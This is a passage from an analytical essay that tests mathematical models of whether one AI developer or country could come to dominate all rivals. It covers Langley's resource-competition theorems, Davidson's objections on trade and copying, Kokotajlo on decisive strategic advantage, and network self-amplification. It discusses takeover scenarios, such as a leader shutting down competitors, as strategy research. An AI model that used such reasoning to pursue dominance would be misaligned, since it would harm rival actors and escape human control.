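This example also shows that superexponential growth isn't enough to produce a ratio singleton. If two countries have the same saving rate and technology, but one has twice as much capital, their capital stocks grow at the same percentage rate on every date, so the richer country stays exactly twice as rich throughout the explosion. The lag between them shrinks as growth speeds up. The argument for a fixed lag fails here because each country's growth depends on the technology available on that date as well as its own capital. If each country had its own technology instead, and one was always 10% ahead, the ratio of their outputs would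 grow without bound.

### Luck

So far, the leader has been whoever started ahead. The balls-in-bins process adds chance, but the same distinction still holds. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, studied the version described earlier, in which a bin with n balls gets the next one with probability proportional to n^p. Oliveira explains that the bins can be thought of as competing products and the balls as customers who prefer popular ones.

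According to Oliveira, Drinea and colleagues proved that for p above 1 a single bin gets all but a negligible fraction of the balls. Work on a model of how nerve cells grow led to a stronger result, full monopoly, in which that bin gets all but a finite number of the balls.

The proof of the stronger result treats the bins as independent processes. A bin with n balls receives its next ball after a random time with mean 1/f(n), regardless of what happens in the other bins. In the standard version, f(n) is n^p. Listing all the arrivals in order of time gives exactly the same probabilities as the original process, in which the bins seem to compete for every ball.

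On average, a bin needs a total time of 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + ... to collect infinitely many balls. This sum is the counterpart of Ord's integral. If it is finite, every bin would blow up in finite time, and the probability that two bins blow up at the same time is zero. The first bin to blow up collects infinitely many balls while each of the others still has a finite number, just as the follower in the table was left at 11. When the model counts balls instead of time, this blow-up appears as monopoly.

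Whether one bin leads permanently depends on the lag, which is the difference between the times at which two bins reach their nth ball. The lag changes randomly with each new wait, but these changes tend to shrink if f(n) grows. Its variance is at most 2/f(1)^2 + 2/f(2)^2 + ... plus a fixed amount for any difference in the starting numbers. If that sum is finite, the lag converges to a fixed value and one bin eventually stays ahead. With f(n) = n^p, this happens when p is above one half. Iyer extends the result to waiting times with almost any probability distribution, showing that, apart from ties, one agent leads permanently exactly when the lag converges.

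These two conditions also classify the rule f(n) = n log n, if each bin starts with at least two balls. The sum of 1/f(n) is infinite, so there is no monopoly, and every bin keeps growing. The sum of 1/f(n)^2 is finite, so the lag settles at a fixed value. But the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the ratio of the leader's balls to any other bin's grows without bound. The leader is therefore a ratio singleton, and its share of the balls tends to 1.

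### Dates

Divergence in the limit does not determine when one agent will dominate another. If two agents start out equal and their exponential growth rates differ by one percentage point per year, the ratio between them reaches 10 after about 230 years, 100 after 460 and 1,000 after 690. Without a known threshold for domination, the date is uncertain by centuries even if the model's growth rates are exactly right.

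A blow-up has the advantage that the choice of threshold barely affects the date. In the worked example with p = 2, the ratio reaches 10 at time 0.899, 100 at 0.908 and infinity at 0.909. But the date is only as reliable as the assumed growth law. If p is 1.5 instead of 2, the leader's blow-up moves from time 0.91 to 1.91, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell these exponents apart with confidence.

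A law that leads to a blow-up is also not necessarily faster over any period that matters. For example, S' = S^1.001 blows up and S' = S log S does not. Yet with starts of 2.2 and 2 again, the leader is twice as capable as the follower by about time 2 under S log S, but not until about time 862 under S^1.001. Once capability passes about 2.7, S log S gives faster growth until capability reaches a number with almost 4,000 digits. For this reason, Ord warns that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless one already knows the form of the growth law.

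### Changes of scale

Taking logarithms can remove a divergence, as it did for the capabilities e^(2t) and e^t. The same happens under S' = S log S, where starting capabilities a and b give the logarithms (log a)e^t and (log b)e^t, whose ratio is constant. If the agents start at 2.2 and 2, the logarithm of the leader's capability is 14% larger at both time 0 and time 5, even though the ratio of the capabilities themselves is 1.4 million at time 5.

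Changing the scale can also create a ratio singleton. With p = 1/2, the ratio of capabilities tends to 1, but the difference between them grows without bound. If a modeller measures capability as e^S instead of S, the ratio becomes e raised to that difference, and the leader becomes a ratio singleton even though the agents and their behaviour are unchanged.

Chess has two scales of this kind, as Ord points out. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Suppose two chess programs start with equal ratings and gain 100 and 50 Elo points a year. The ratio of their ratings never exceeds 2. But a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so after 16 years, when the gap is 800 points, the odds are a hundred to one, and they keep growing. The strength scale is the right one for measuring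 domination in chess because its ratios give the odds of winning, but no comparable scale exists for general capability.

A blow-up is much harder to remove by rescaling. Let h be any rescaling that preserves the order of capabilities and has no upper limit. When the leader blows up, h(leader) is infinite and h(follower) is still finite, so their ratio becomes infinite on the same date as on the original scale. Rescaling does change the ratio before that date. At time 0.908 in the worked example, the ratio is 84 on the original scale and 2.9 after taking logarithms.

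The condition that the scale has no upper limit is essential. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability, which can go to infinity on a date when the success rate only reaches 100%. If the leader never fails and the follower fails once every 11 hours on average, the leader is infinitely far ahead by this measure. But on one-hour tasks, assuming failures come at random, the follower succeeds 91% of the time and the leader 100%. Ord makes a similar point about the length of tasks an AI can complete, a widely used measure from the AI evaluation group METR. An infinite score would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test.

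The capability scale in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* has an upper limit of this sort. Capability rises as an AI's errors on a set of benchmarks fall towards irreducible floors. If the floors are irreducible, capability has a finite maximum, and the blow-up to infinity that the paper sets out to test for cannot happen. The paper also counts an infinite rate of improvement at a finite capability as a singularity, and this would still be possible.

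### Ceilings

Suppose that capability in the worked example cannot exceed 1,000. Each agent follows S' = S^2 until it reaches that level and then stops. The leader gets there at time 0.908, when the follower is at 10.9, so the ratio peaks at about 92. The follower reaches 1,000 one lag later, at time 0.999, and the ratio is 1 from then on. Judged by the long-run limit, the outcome is multipolar, just as it would be if the two agents had been equal all along.

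Raising the ceiling to a million raises the peak ratio to about 91,000, but the follower still reaches the ceiling one lag after the leader. Ord models a gradual slowdown by subtracting a term that starts small and eventually cancels all further growth. The ratio still returns to 1, because both agents follow the same growth law, which keeps the lag fixed, and their percentage growth rates fall to zero.

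If the percentage growth rate levels off at some maximum, the ratio levels off as well. With a six-month lag and a fastest possible doubling time of one month, the ratio settles at 64 and stays there while capability keeps doubling every month. If the absolute rate of growth levels off instead, so that capability grows linearly, the ratio falls back toward 1.

Even when agents have different growth laws and ceilings, a finite ceiling on the leader's capability rules out a ratio singleton as long as at least one rival's capability doesn't shrink towards zero. The ratio of the leader's capability to that rival's can never exceed the leader's ceiling divided by the rival's lowest capability. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes capability will actually become infinite, and most expect some limit to stop it first. If they are right, every outcome is multipolar by Langley's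 definition unless the leader ruins or destroys all its rivals, so the definition isn't much use for telling possible futures apart.

A ceiling does not remove the temporary lead. In the worked example, the leader is at least ten times as capable as the follower from time 0.899 to time 0.990, a period of about one lag. That is 33 days if the unit of time is a year, or 11 months if it is a decade. Whether the leader could take control in that time depends on what it can do to the follower, and these equations give it no way to affect the follower.

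## The case for one dominant agent: competition for shared resources

A leader can hold a follower back by taking the resources that both of them need. In Langley's model, an agent's speed of improvement depends on its share of a common pool, which might consist of computing power, energy or money, and more capable agents get larger shares. The model makes five assumptions:

- Each agent improves itself by the growth law S' = S^p, slowed in proportion to its share of the pool.
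- An agent's share is proportional to S^α. If the resource exponent α is 1, an agent that is twice as capable gets twice as much. If α is 2, it gets four times as much.
- The pool has a fixed size, so whatever share one agent gains, the others lose.
- There is a threshold, T, that agents can reach, and p is greater than 1 above it.
- The agents start with unequal capabilities.

If the whole pool counts as 1, agent i's capability follows

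S_i' = S_i^(α+p) / D

where D is the sum of S_j^α over all the agents.

In an earlier post as ninjahawk, Langley credits the growth law to Yudkowsky and bases the share rule on Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources. Neither source supplies the whole assumption. Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on their own chips has p = 2 at every level, so it has no threshold. Omohundro's argument explains why an agent would want resources but not how many a given lead would bring, so it doesn't supply a value for α.

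### Below the threshold

Theorem 3.2 says that the leader's capability ratio to the follower diverges in the limit. The obstacle to proving it is D, which ties each agent's growth to the other's. But D is the same for both agents at any moment, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

dS_1 / dS_2 = S_1^(α+p) / S_2^(α+p)

With S_1 on one side and S_2 on the other, both sides can be integrated. Unless α + p is exactly 1, the result is

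S_2^(1-α-p) - S_1^(1-α-p) = c

where c depends only on the starting capabilities. Suppose α + p is greater than 1. The powers are then negative, and c is positive because the leader started ahead. The leader always has at least half the pool, so its capability grows without bound and its term in the equation shrinks to zero. The follower's term must therefore approach c, which means that the follower's capability approaches a finite level. The ratio goes to infinity.

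Under the same equation, an agent's percentage growth rate is S^(α+p-1)/D, so the leader grows faster in percentage terms only if α + p exceeds 1. If α + p equals 1, the two rates are equal and the ratio stays constant. If α + p is below 1, the ratio tends to 1.

For example, let α be 0.25 and p be 0.5, with starting capabilities of 100 and 1. The leader begins with about three times the follower's resources and always has the larger share. But its lead shrinks. It is 2.65 times as capable as the follower when its capability reaches 10,000, and 9% more capable when it reaches 100 million. This happens because improvements get harder to find faster than the extra resources come in. Below the threshold, then, the agents' capabilities can converge in this model, giving a multipolar outcome, even when the agents compete for all resources.

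Hirshleifer (1995) reaches a similar condition in economics. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* studies rivals who can seize and defend resources with no authority above them, and who divide their effort between production and fighting. Its "decisiveness parameter" corresponds to α, since it sets how steeply the returns to fighting rise with effort. In this model, anarchy lasts only if the parameter is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Langley's agents don't choose between producing and fighting, and they can't starve, so the two conditions aren't interchangeable. But in both models, several rivals last only if strength converts poorly into resources.

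In Langley's model, convergence below the threshold T is temporary because the fourth assumption guarantees that some agent reaches T. Above T, p exceeds 1, so α + p does too, and whatever lead remains starts to grow again.

### How fast the ratio grows

Langley states in Section 5 of the paper that the ratio grows exponentially. This would be true if the two agents had constant but different percentage growth rates, as in textbook ecology models of two species competing for food, but here the rates change as the agents grow.

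With α = 1, p = 0.5, the leader at 1.1 and the follower at 1, the constant c is 1 - 1/√1.1, or about 0.0465, and the follower's capability can never exceed 1/c^2, or about 462. The timing is easy to calculate because the sum of the square roots of the two capabilities rises by exactly half a unit per unit of time.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 26 | 79 | 40 | 2 |
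| 118 | 2,160 | 216 | 10 |
| 421 | 37,400 | 374 | 100 |
| 1,350 | 433,000 | 433 | 1,000 |
| 4,290 | 4.5 million | 453 | 10,000 |

Once the leader has nearly the whole pool, the ratio of its capability to the follower's grows roughly as the square of time. The leader grows almost as if it were alone, by S' = S^0.5, so its capability is roughly t^2/4. The follower has nearly stopped growing, so the ratio is roughly t^2/1,850. Each further factor of ten takes about three times as long as the one before (303 units, then 932, then 2,940), whereas under exponential growth each would take the same time.

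The leader still becomes a ratio singleton, so the theorem holds, but domination takes much longer than the exponential rate suggests.

### More than two agents

Langley leaves the general case of N agents as a conjecture. When all the agents have the same growth exponent and α + p exceeds 1, the equation above already settles who wins. D now has N terms, but every agent's equation contains the same D, so it still cancels when one equation is divided by another. Each follower therefore satisfies

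S_i^(1-α-p) = S_1^(1-α-p) + c_i

with its own positive constant c_i. Each follower's capability has a finite upper limit, while the leader, with at least 1/N of the pool, grows without bound. The agent that starts ahead becomes the ratio singleton.

A follower's limit depends only on its own starting value and the leader's. In the example above, a third agent that starts at 0.5 levels off at about 4.7. Adding a thousand more agents that start behind the leader would slow every agent down by dividing the pool further, but the limits would still be 462 and 4.7.

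The same result follows if we measure time on a shared clock that runs at a speed of 1/D. On this clock, each agent follows S' = S^(α+p) and has no effect on the others, so the results for isolated agents with a common growth law apply, with α + p in place of p. For example, the lag between two agents is constant on this clock. The leader reaches infinity at a finite clock reading, while every other agent is still finite. If p is below 1, the clock slows so much as D grows that it never reaches that reading in ordinary time.

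Oliveira uses the same device, treating balls and bins as independent processes, with a feedback exponent that corresponds to α + p. But in that model, luck can overturn a 10% lead unless the lead consists of many small gains. With an exponent of 1.5 and two bins, applying Oliveira's method gives the leader roughly a 60% chance of monopoly if the bins start with 11 balls and 10, about 83% if they start with 110 and 100, and 99.9% if they start with 1,100 and 1,000.

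The result for N agents also requires them to be equally good at turning resources into capability. If α + p is 1.5, a follower that starts with 10% less capability than the leader still wins if it gets over 5.4% more improvement from the same resources. Differences of that size would be common among real developers and hard to measure.

### Past the threshold

Theorem 3.4 covers the moment when the leader has crossed T and the follower has not. With two agents, the leader's share is at least one half, so

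S_1' ≥ ½ S_1^p

with p greater than 1. Any quantity that grows at least this fast becomes infinite within a finite time. The follower is still below T, where p is less than 1. Even with the whole pool, it could not become infinite in finite time, so on the leader's blow-up date the ratio is infinite.

Suppose the threshold T is 10 and p equals 1.3 above it. The leader would blow up 1.67 time units after crossing the threshold if it had the entire pool, and 3.34 units after if it had only half. The actual time lies between the two. With N agents, the leader is guaranteed 1/N of the pool, so it blows up at most N times 1.67 units after crossing.

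The follower doesn't have to be below T for the leader to blow up first. If all the agents obey the same law on a shared clock, the leader reaches infinity while every rival is still finite, even if they all crossed T just behind it.

This result is odd because the leader reaches infinite capability using a fixed pool of resources. The pool determines how resources are divided among agents, but it doesn't limit how much capability an agent can gain from its share. The acceleration comes entirely from the assumption that p exceeds 1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, which Langley calls the closest earlier formal work, instead models compute, data and energy as growing with capability, and looks for upper limits on growth in physics and information theory.

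### What the simulations add

ninjahawk ran the model on a computer many times. In 200 runs with ten agents each, the initial leader won every time, and the others dropped out in order, the weakest first. This is a good check that the code works, but it isn't independent evidence. Without random noise, agents that obey the same law can never overtake each other, so 200 out of 200 was the only possible score.

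At time 6.8, the leader was 1.55 times as capable as the follower without a threshold and 19 million times as capable with one (p = 1.3 above T). The post calls this a phase change, but the 19 million figure mostly reflects the choice of 6.8, because choosing a different time near a blow-up can give almost any ratio.

The post also fits a formula to the time the leader takes to get ten times ahead. This time rises almost in proportion to the number of agents, as expected when they begin by splitting the pool N ways. Doubling the initial gap shortens the time by only about a tenth.

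Late entrants threatened the leader only before it crossed the threshold, or very soon afterwards. The post measures how capable a newcomer would have to be to displace the incumbent, as a multiple of the incumbent's original capability:

| Time since the incumbent crossed T | Capability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 1.1 | 19 times |
| 2.1 | 2,356 times |
| 3.2 | more than 1,000,000 times |

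A newcomer that follows the same growth law as the incumbent wins if it enters above the incumbent's current level and loses if it enters below. The table is therefore just the incumbent's growth curve. It shows how hard it would be to start from nothing, but a rival developer wouldn't have to do that if it could get hold of the incumbent's methods.

In further runs, newcomers arrived at random with widely varying capabilities. The incumbent survived 99% of the time at an arrival rate of 0.01 per time unit, 88% at 0.25, 48% at 1 and never at 6.31. The post gives a critical rate of about 0.25, though these figures look more like a gradual decline than a sudden change.

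All the simulations cap capability, since a computer can't follow it to infinity. Like any ceiling, the cap rules out a ratio singleton, but competition for resources can still make a lead last much longer than acceleration alone can. In the example with α = 1 and p = 0.5, suppose each agent stops at a capability of one million. If the agents have separate pools of equal size, the follower reaches the cap 0.1 time units after the leader. If they share one pool, the leader reaches it at about time 2,000 and keeps almost all the resources. The follower then arrives about 95,000 units later, a delay almost 50 times as long as the leader took to reach the cap.

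This long lead requires no blow-up, and it is a better argument for lasting dominance than the infinite ratios are.

### Separate pools

The post's most surprising result is that one agent can dominate even when the two share no resources. In its runs, the average ratio at time 15 was 265,477 when the agents' resource pools overlapped completely, 85,290 when they overlapped by half, 3,612 when they overlapped by a tenth, and 1,103 when they didn't overlap.

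The fixed lag explains the last figure. Two agents with separate, equal pools follow the same growth law without affecting each other, so the lag between them stays constant, and above the threshold the ratio of their capabilities rises without bound. This result depends on the pools being equally rich. With p = 1.3 and both agents above T, a follower that starts with 10% less capability wins if its pool lets it grow more than 3.2% faster.

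ninjahawk concludes from this result that several agents can coexist only if one of them is "fundamentally incapable" of reaching accelerating growth. This can't be right as stated, because if only one agent can accelerate, it blows up alone, which is the clearest singleton in the model. Coexistence requires that neither agent accelerates and, if they draw on a shared pool rather than separate ones, that α + p is also at most 1.

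Langley presents the finding as a correction to Bostrom's 2005 essay, which Langley says offers separate resource niches as a way for several agents to coexist. The essay doesn't discuss niches or separate pools. Its nearest passages, on distant singletons and independent space colonies, are about who can interfere with whom, and two agents with entirely separate resources can still interfere with each other.

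Bostrom also suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security. This leader deliberately holds its rivals back, whereas the leader in Langley's model only grows and collects its share.

Yudkowsky's informal case for a single winner more closely resembles the runs on separate pools. If the leader's capability rises sharply while its nearest competitor is seven days behind, those seven days become a large technological lead, and the leader can shut down or restrict any competitor it chooses. In an extreme version, which even Yudkowsky finds implausible, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, and the runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds.

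Neither story depends on a contest over resources. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a small number of leading projects that keep most of their research to themselves, with AI designs so different that improvements to one can't easily be moved to another. He expects a local explosion mainly because he thinks the returns on self-improvement will be large enough to outweigh most other uncertainties. He also grants that open-source chess programs had sped up progress, and that this made the alternative harder to dismiss.

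### Noise

The post's noise trials applied random percentage shocks to two agents, with 300 runs at each noise level. The agent that began 10% ahead won every run under the weakest noise and 47% of runs under the strongest, but one agent came to dominate in every run. The post concludes that noise can determine which agent becomes the singleton but not whether there is one.

Langley's paper withdraws that claim, which the trials supported only weakly. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 runs would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures. Strong noise alone also creates large gaps. At the highest noise level tested, two agents with independent shocks and no self-improvement would be more than tenfold apart at time 15 about two-thirds of the time.

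Theorem 7.1 replaces the claim with a probability. If an agent's growth is accelerating but the agent also receives random percentage shocks that average zero, the probability of blow-up is strictly between 0 and 1.

Shocks that average zero still drag capability down in the long run, since a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves only 75% of the original. The agent is therefore in a race between acceleration and decay. Whether it blows up depends on a single random total, the shocks' cumulative effect on growth over all time, which has to exceed a fixed amount. Dufresne worked out the exact distribution of such totals in 1990, and *Beta-gamma algebra identities and Lie-theoretic exponential functionals of Brownian motion* (2014) gives a short proof. For S' = rS^2 plus shocks of size σ, the identity turns Langley's theorem into a formula:

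probability of blow-up = 1 - exp(-2rS(0)/σ^2)

With r and the starting capability both equal to 1, the probability is 99.97% when σ is 0.5, 86% when σ is 1, and 39% when σ is 2. A higher starting capability raises the probability, because acceleration is stronger at the start, before decay has reduced capability.

This formula assumes that growth follows the square law at every level, so an agent that fails shrinks towards zero. In the full model, an agent that falls below T returns to the slower law, with p below 1, under which small agents have high percentage growth rates. An agent with its own pool would recover, reach T again and get another chance to blow up. With unlimited chances, it is certain to do so eventually. The withdrawn claim may therefore be closer to the truth than it looks, at least for a single agent with unlimited time, though noise could still delay the blow-up beyond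 any period of practical interest.

### Where the threshold comes from

The model assumes the threshold T rather than deriving it from how AI research works, and ninjahawk acknowledges that the clean switch from slowing to accelerating growth is a simplification. Langley also fits growth curves to data, but the theorems take T as given.

Yudkowsky makes an informal argument for something like a single dominant agent. He expects a self-improving mind either to "bottleneck", because it isn't clever enough to find improvements that matter, or to break through into rapid growth. Minds that improve slowly and steadily would fall in a narrow range between the two and would be moving towards the breakthrough.

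He is very unsure where the border lies. His median guess is that crossing it takes much more than a better optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster), but significantly less than a fast, highly parallel AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann. He also leaves open the possibility that no affordable amount of computing would let an AI below human level improve itself to that level. People would then have to improve it until it could do computer science as well as they can.

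This supports a threshold for getting started, but Langley needs a stronger claim. An agent that crosses this threshold could grow quickly for a while and then slow down as improvements run out. Theorem 3.4 requires p to stay above 1 at every level beyond T. If p exceeds 1 only over a limited range and then falls far enough that α + p is below 1, the leader pulls away within that range, but the ratio eventually returns to 1.

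## The case for several lasting agents: trade, copying and shared research

In the models so far, agents either ignore each other or compete for the same resources. Real developers and countries also trade and copy each other's work, which is the main reason to expect several agents to last.

Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world tests the case for a single winner against such links. Its author, Tom Davidson, starts with countries that share nothing. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up. In his illustration, every country's output follows

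Y(t) = Y0 / (1 - kY0t)

where Y0 is the country's starting output and k is the same for all. This is the growth law with p = 2, so whichever country starts out largest outgrows the others.

At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the lag stays at 14 years. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, so its output is 128 times its rival's and over 99% of their combined total. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

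He then considers what trade, dependence on other countries and copying would do to this result. (He also asks whether a bloc that outgrew outsiders would set a precedent for splitting itself.)

### Trade

Davidson treats countries that trade extensively as a single economy whose growth depends on their combined output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries formed one trading bloc, it would outgrow the United States.

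For example, suppose that one country produces 25% of world output and five others produce 15% each, with p = 2. If nobody trades, the largest country's output becomes infinite first, and by then each of the others has reached only 2.5 times its starting level. If the five smaller countries trade as one economy, their bloc starts with 75% of world output and its output becomes infinite first. By then, the largest country's output has reached 1.5 times its starting level.

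The benefit of merging comes from accelerating growth. In this model, merging n equal economies multiplies their total growth by n^(p-1). For five economies, that is a factor of 5 if p is 2, and no gain if p is 1. The trade objection is therefore strongest when growth accelerates, which is the same assumption that makes a single winner look likely.

A country or bloc then needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now 1 to 3, also rose eightfold, the United States would produce 73% of the total. The same calculation for China gives two-thirds. This is a loose analogy, since Britain's rise took 400 years and stopped far short of half.

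By Davidson's figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, so they might not have to wait if they acted as a bloc. But turning a narrow majority into dominance takes a lot of growth. With p = 2, the bloc would reach 99% of world output only after growing about 4,850-fold, while the outsiders grew 50-fold. Physical limits could easily stop this growth before then.

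Under the ratio definition, trade produces a multipolar outcome only among the trading partners. If the members of a bloc keep fixed shares of its output, none of them becomes a ratio singleton, even if the bloc leaves everyone else far behind. But a bloc that far ahead becomes a ratio singleton itself if the modeller counts it as one agent.

### Dependence on other countries

A leader with more than half of world output could stop trading and grow alone, but no country makes everything it needs. Davidson suggests the leader could still break off suddenly and accept the loss, decouple gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate terms that preserve its lead.

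A leader that suddenly breaks with the others could lose its lead if it depends on them more than they depend on it. For example, a leader with 60% of world output falls behind the others combined if its output drops to a third of its earlier level while they keep more than half of theirs.

Davidson expects the loss to be brief because growth will already be very fast, but under his formula the recovery time depends on how fast the economy was growing at the break. With p = 2, a country that loses two-thirds of its output also loses two-thirds of its growth rate. Regaining its earlier output then takes four times as long as its next doubling would have taken. If output was about to double in a week, recovery takes four weeks. At today's 3% growth, it would take about 67 years. A leader that separates too early could therefore lose its lead.

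This objection supports a multipolar outcome in Bostrom's sense. A supplier with a negligible share of world output can still constrain the leader if nobody else can make its product. Neither ratios nor shares of output would show this.

### Copying

Davidson finds copying the most convincing of the objections. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods. In AI, he thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Rivals can also train on the output of any model the leader sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

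The leader's own companies would resist a ban on such sales. When an American firm sells a new technology to a German one, both firms gain. But other German firms also learn something about how to make it, which lowers America's share of future output, and neither firm in the sale has a reason to care about that.

Davidson also expects AI labour to be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too.

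Davidson thinks a country or bloc could still outgrow the rest if it has more than half of world output, accepts a short-term loss, coordinates well internally and works hard to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely candidate is the United States and its allies, if they extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in one country might also make the effort. Davidson is unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

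A single company would find secrecy easier than a country, but it would start much further behind. Davidson's example is a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital. Its capital would have to double every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world within nine months. He considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

Copying also won't let rivals catch up if the leader has already claimed resources that nobody can copy. Suppose a country with 90% of world output takes 90% of the solar system's energy. Its rivals may later match its technology, but it will still have nine times their resources. That outcome would be multipolar by the ratio definition, though the rivals probably wouldn't have much influence.

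### How fast copying has to be

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes an equation for copying in its model of how long an agreement between two countries to pause AI development could last. In the model, the country that is behind advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month.

In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower is six months behind and copying supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes and the follower has to do its own research to draw level.

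Gan's capability index runs from 0 to 1 over the period studied, so it can't show a ratio growing without bound. Applying the same rule to the logarithm of capability can. Let d be the fraction of the logarithmic gap that copying closes each month, and g the amount by which the leader's own research grows its capability faster than the follower's own research does. The gap stops widening when copying offsets the leader's advantage, and the ratio settles at

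ratio = e^(g/d)

In Gan's calibration, d is about 0.106. The ratio settles at 1.6 if g is 5 percentage points a month, and at about 110 if g is 50 points. If g keeps rising while d stays fixed, the ratio grows without bound.

Copying at a constant speed therefore can't keep the ratio bounded if the leader's growth accelerates forever. By the lag formula, if growth becomes ten times as fast, the lag must shrink to a tenth for the ratio to stay the same. The case for a bounded ratio depends on whether copying speeds up along with research.

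### Secrecy when AI does the research

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that rivals would not keep up by copying the leader. The essay assumes that AI makes the future resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reads military history as showing that a 30-year technological lead has been enough to take over the world several times since the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough.

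He expected leaks and spying to speed up only slightly, since the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. In his simple model, each project can use every published discovery as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries leads, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total.

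Kokotajlo (2021) later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument was mistaken because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 100 more ideas than a follower who gains 100 a year, so the follower is a year behind. If shared discoveries then make everyone ten times faster, the follower will be only about ten weeks behind, even if the leader's advantage grows to 200 ideas.

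The review compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If both accelerate under their own power, a car that starts three seconds ahead keeps that lead. But if a leading project gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

The fixed lag in the models of isolated agents depends on each agent making all its own progress. Kokotajlo still thought a single company could get a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

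In 2025 he gave Davidson another argument for secrecy. Once AI systems do the research, almost no humans will know the important secrets, so there will be hardly anyone to leak them or to spy on. Human engineers would still take months or years to work out how a product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. A leader with more advanced AI would also be harder to hack.

Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thought that selling and publishing spread more technology than spying does. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that Davidson was assuming both sides have similarly capable AI. If the follower's systems are six months behind during very rapid progress, they may be far worse at working out how the leader's products work.

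The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's. If they do, copying can accelerate with research and the ratio can stay bounded, but otherwise copying falls behind when it matters most. Davidson largely conceded that copying would fall behind in the fastest phase, but he expected software progress to run out eventually. Other countries would then get roughly equal AI, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have become too strong by then.

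Recent data on AI models fit the argument that trailing developers catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers, along with data on which models customers use. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, and the top of the ranking became more crowded. They also kept their own strengths, so the models did not become interchangeable. But the study doesn't separate copying from independent effort, and public rankings don't capture what developers keep private, which is the kind of lead Kokotajlo worries about.

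### When research feeds back through a network

Copying can help the leader as well as helping the follower keep up, because the follower may improve on what it copied and the leader may then learn from the follower. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this exchange.

For a single actor, the model has a self-amplification number, similar to the multiplication factor k in a nuclear reactor. It measures how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research relative to how quickly further research gets harder, counting only the part of the speed-up that survives testing and makes it into the next system. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects die away.

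For several actors, Burtsev uses a matrix K, whose entry in row i and column j measures how strongly an improvement at actor j reproduces itself at actor i. The diagonal entries are the actors' own self-amplification numbers, and the others measure transfers between actors. Once each actor's share of the improvements has settled, improvements across the network grow each cycle by a factor equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The network amplifies improvements if this eigenvalue is above 1.

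Suppose that two laboratories, A and B, each have a self-amplification number of 0.7. Alone, neither amplifies: an improvement of 1 leads to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.343. Now let each also pass on half of every improvement to the other. The matrix is

K = [0.7 0.5; 0.5 0.7]

and its eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.2. If A makes an improvement of size 1, the effects in later cycles are as follows.

| Cycle | Effect at A | Effect at B | Total | Difference |
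|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.860 | 1.728 | 0.008 |

Each cycle, the total grows by 20% and the difference shrinks by 80%. Both laboratories speed up, but A soon has almost no advantage from having made the improvement.

Two actors that don't amplify alone will amplify as a pair if the product of their transfers to each other is greater than the product of their shortfalls, where an actor's shortfall is 1 minus its self-amplification number. Here each transfer is 0.5 and each shortfall is 0.3, so the pair amplifies because 0.25 is greater than 0.09. If B copies from A but A learns nothing from B, the product of the transfers is zero and the pair never amplifies, however much B copies.

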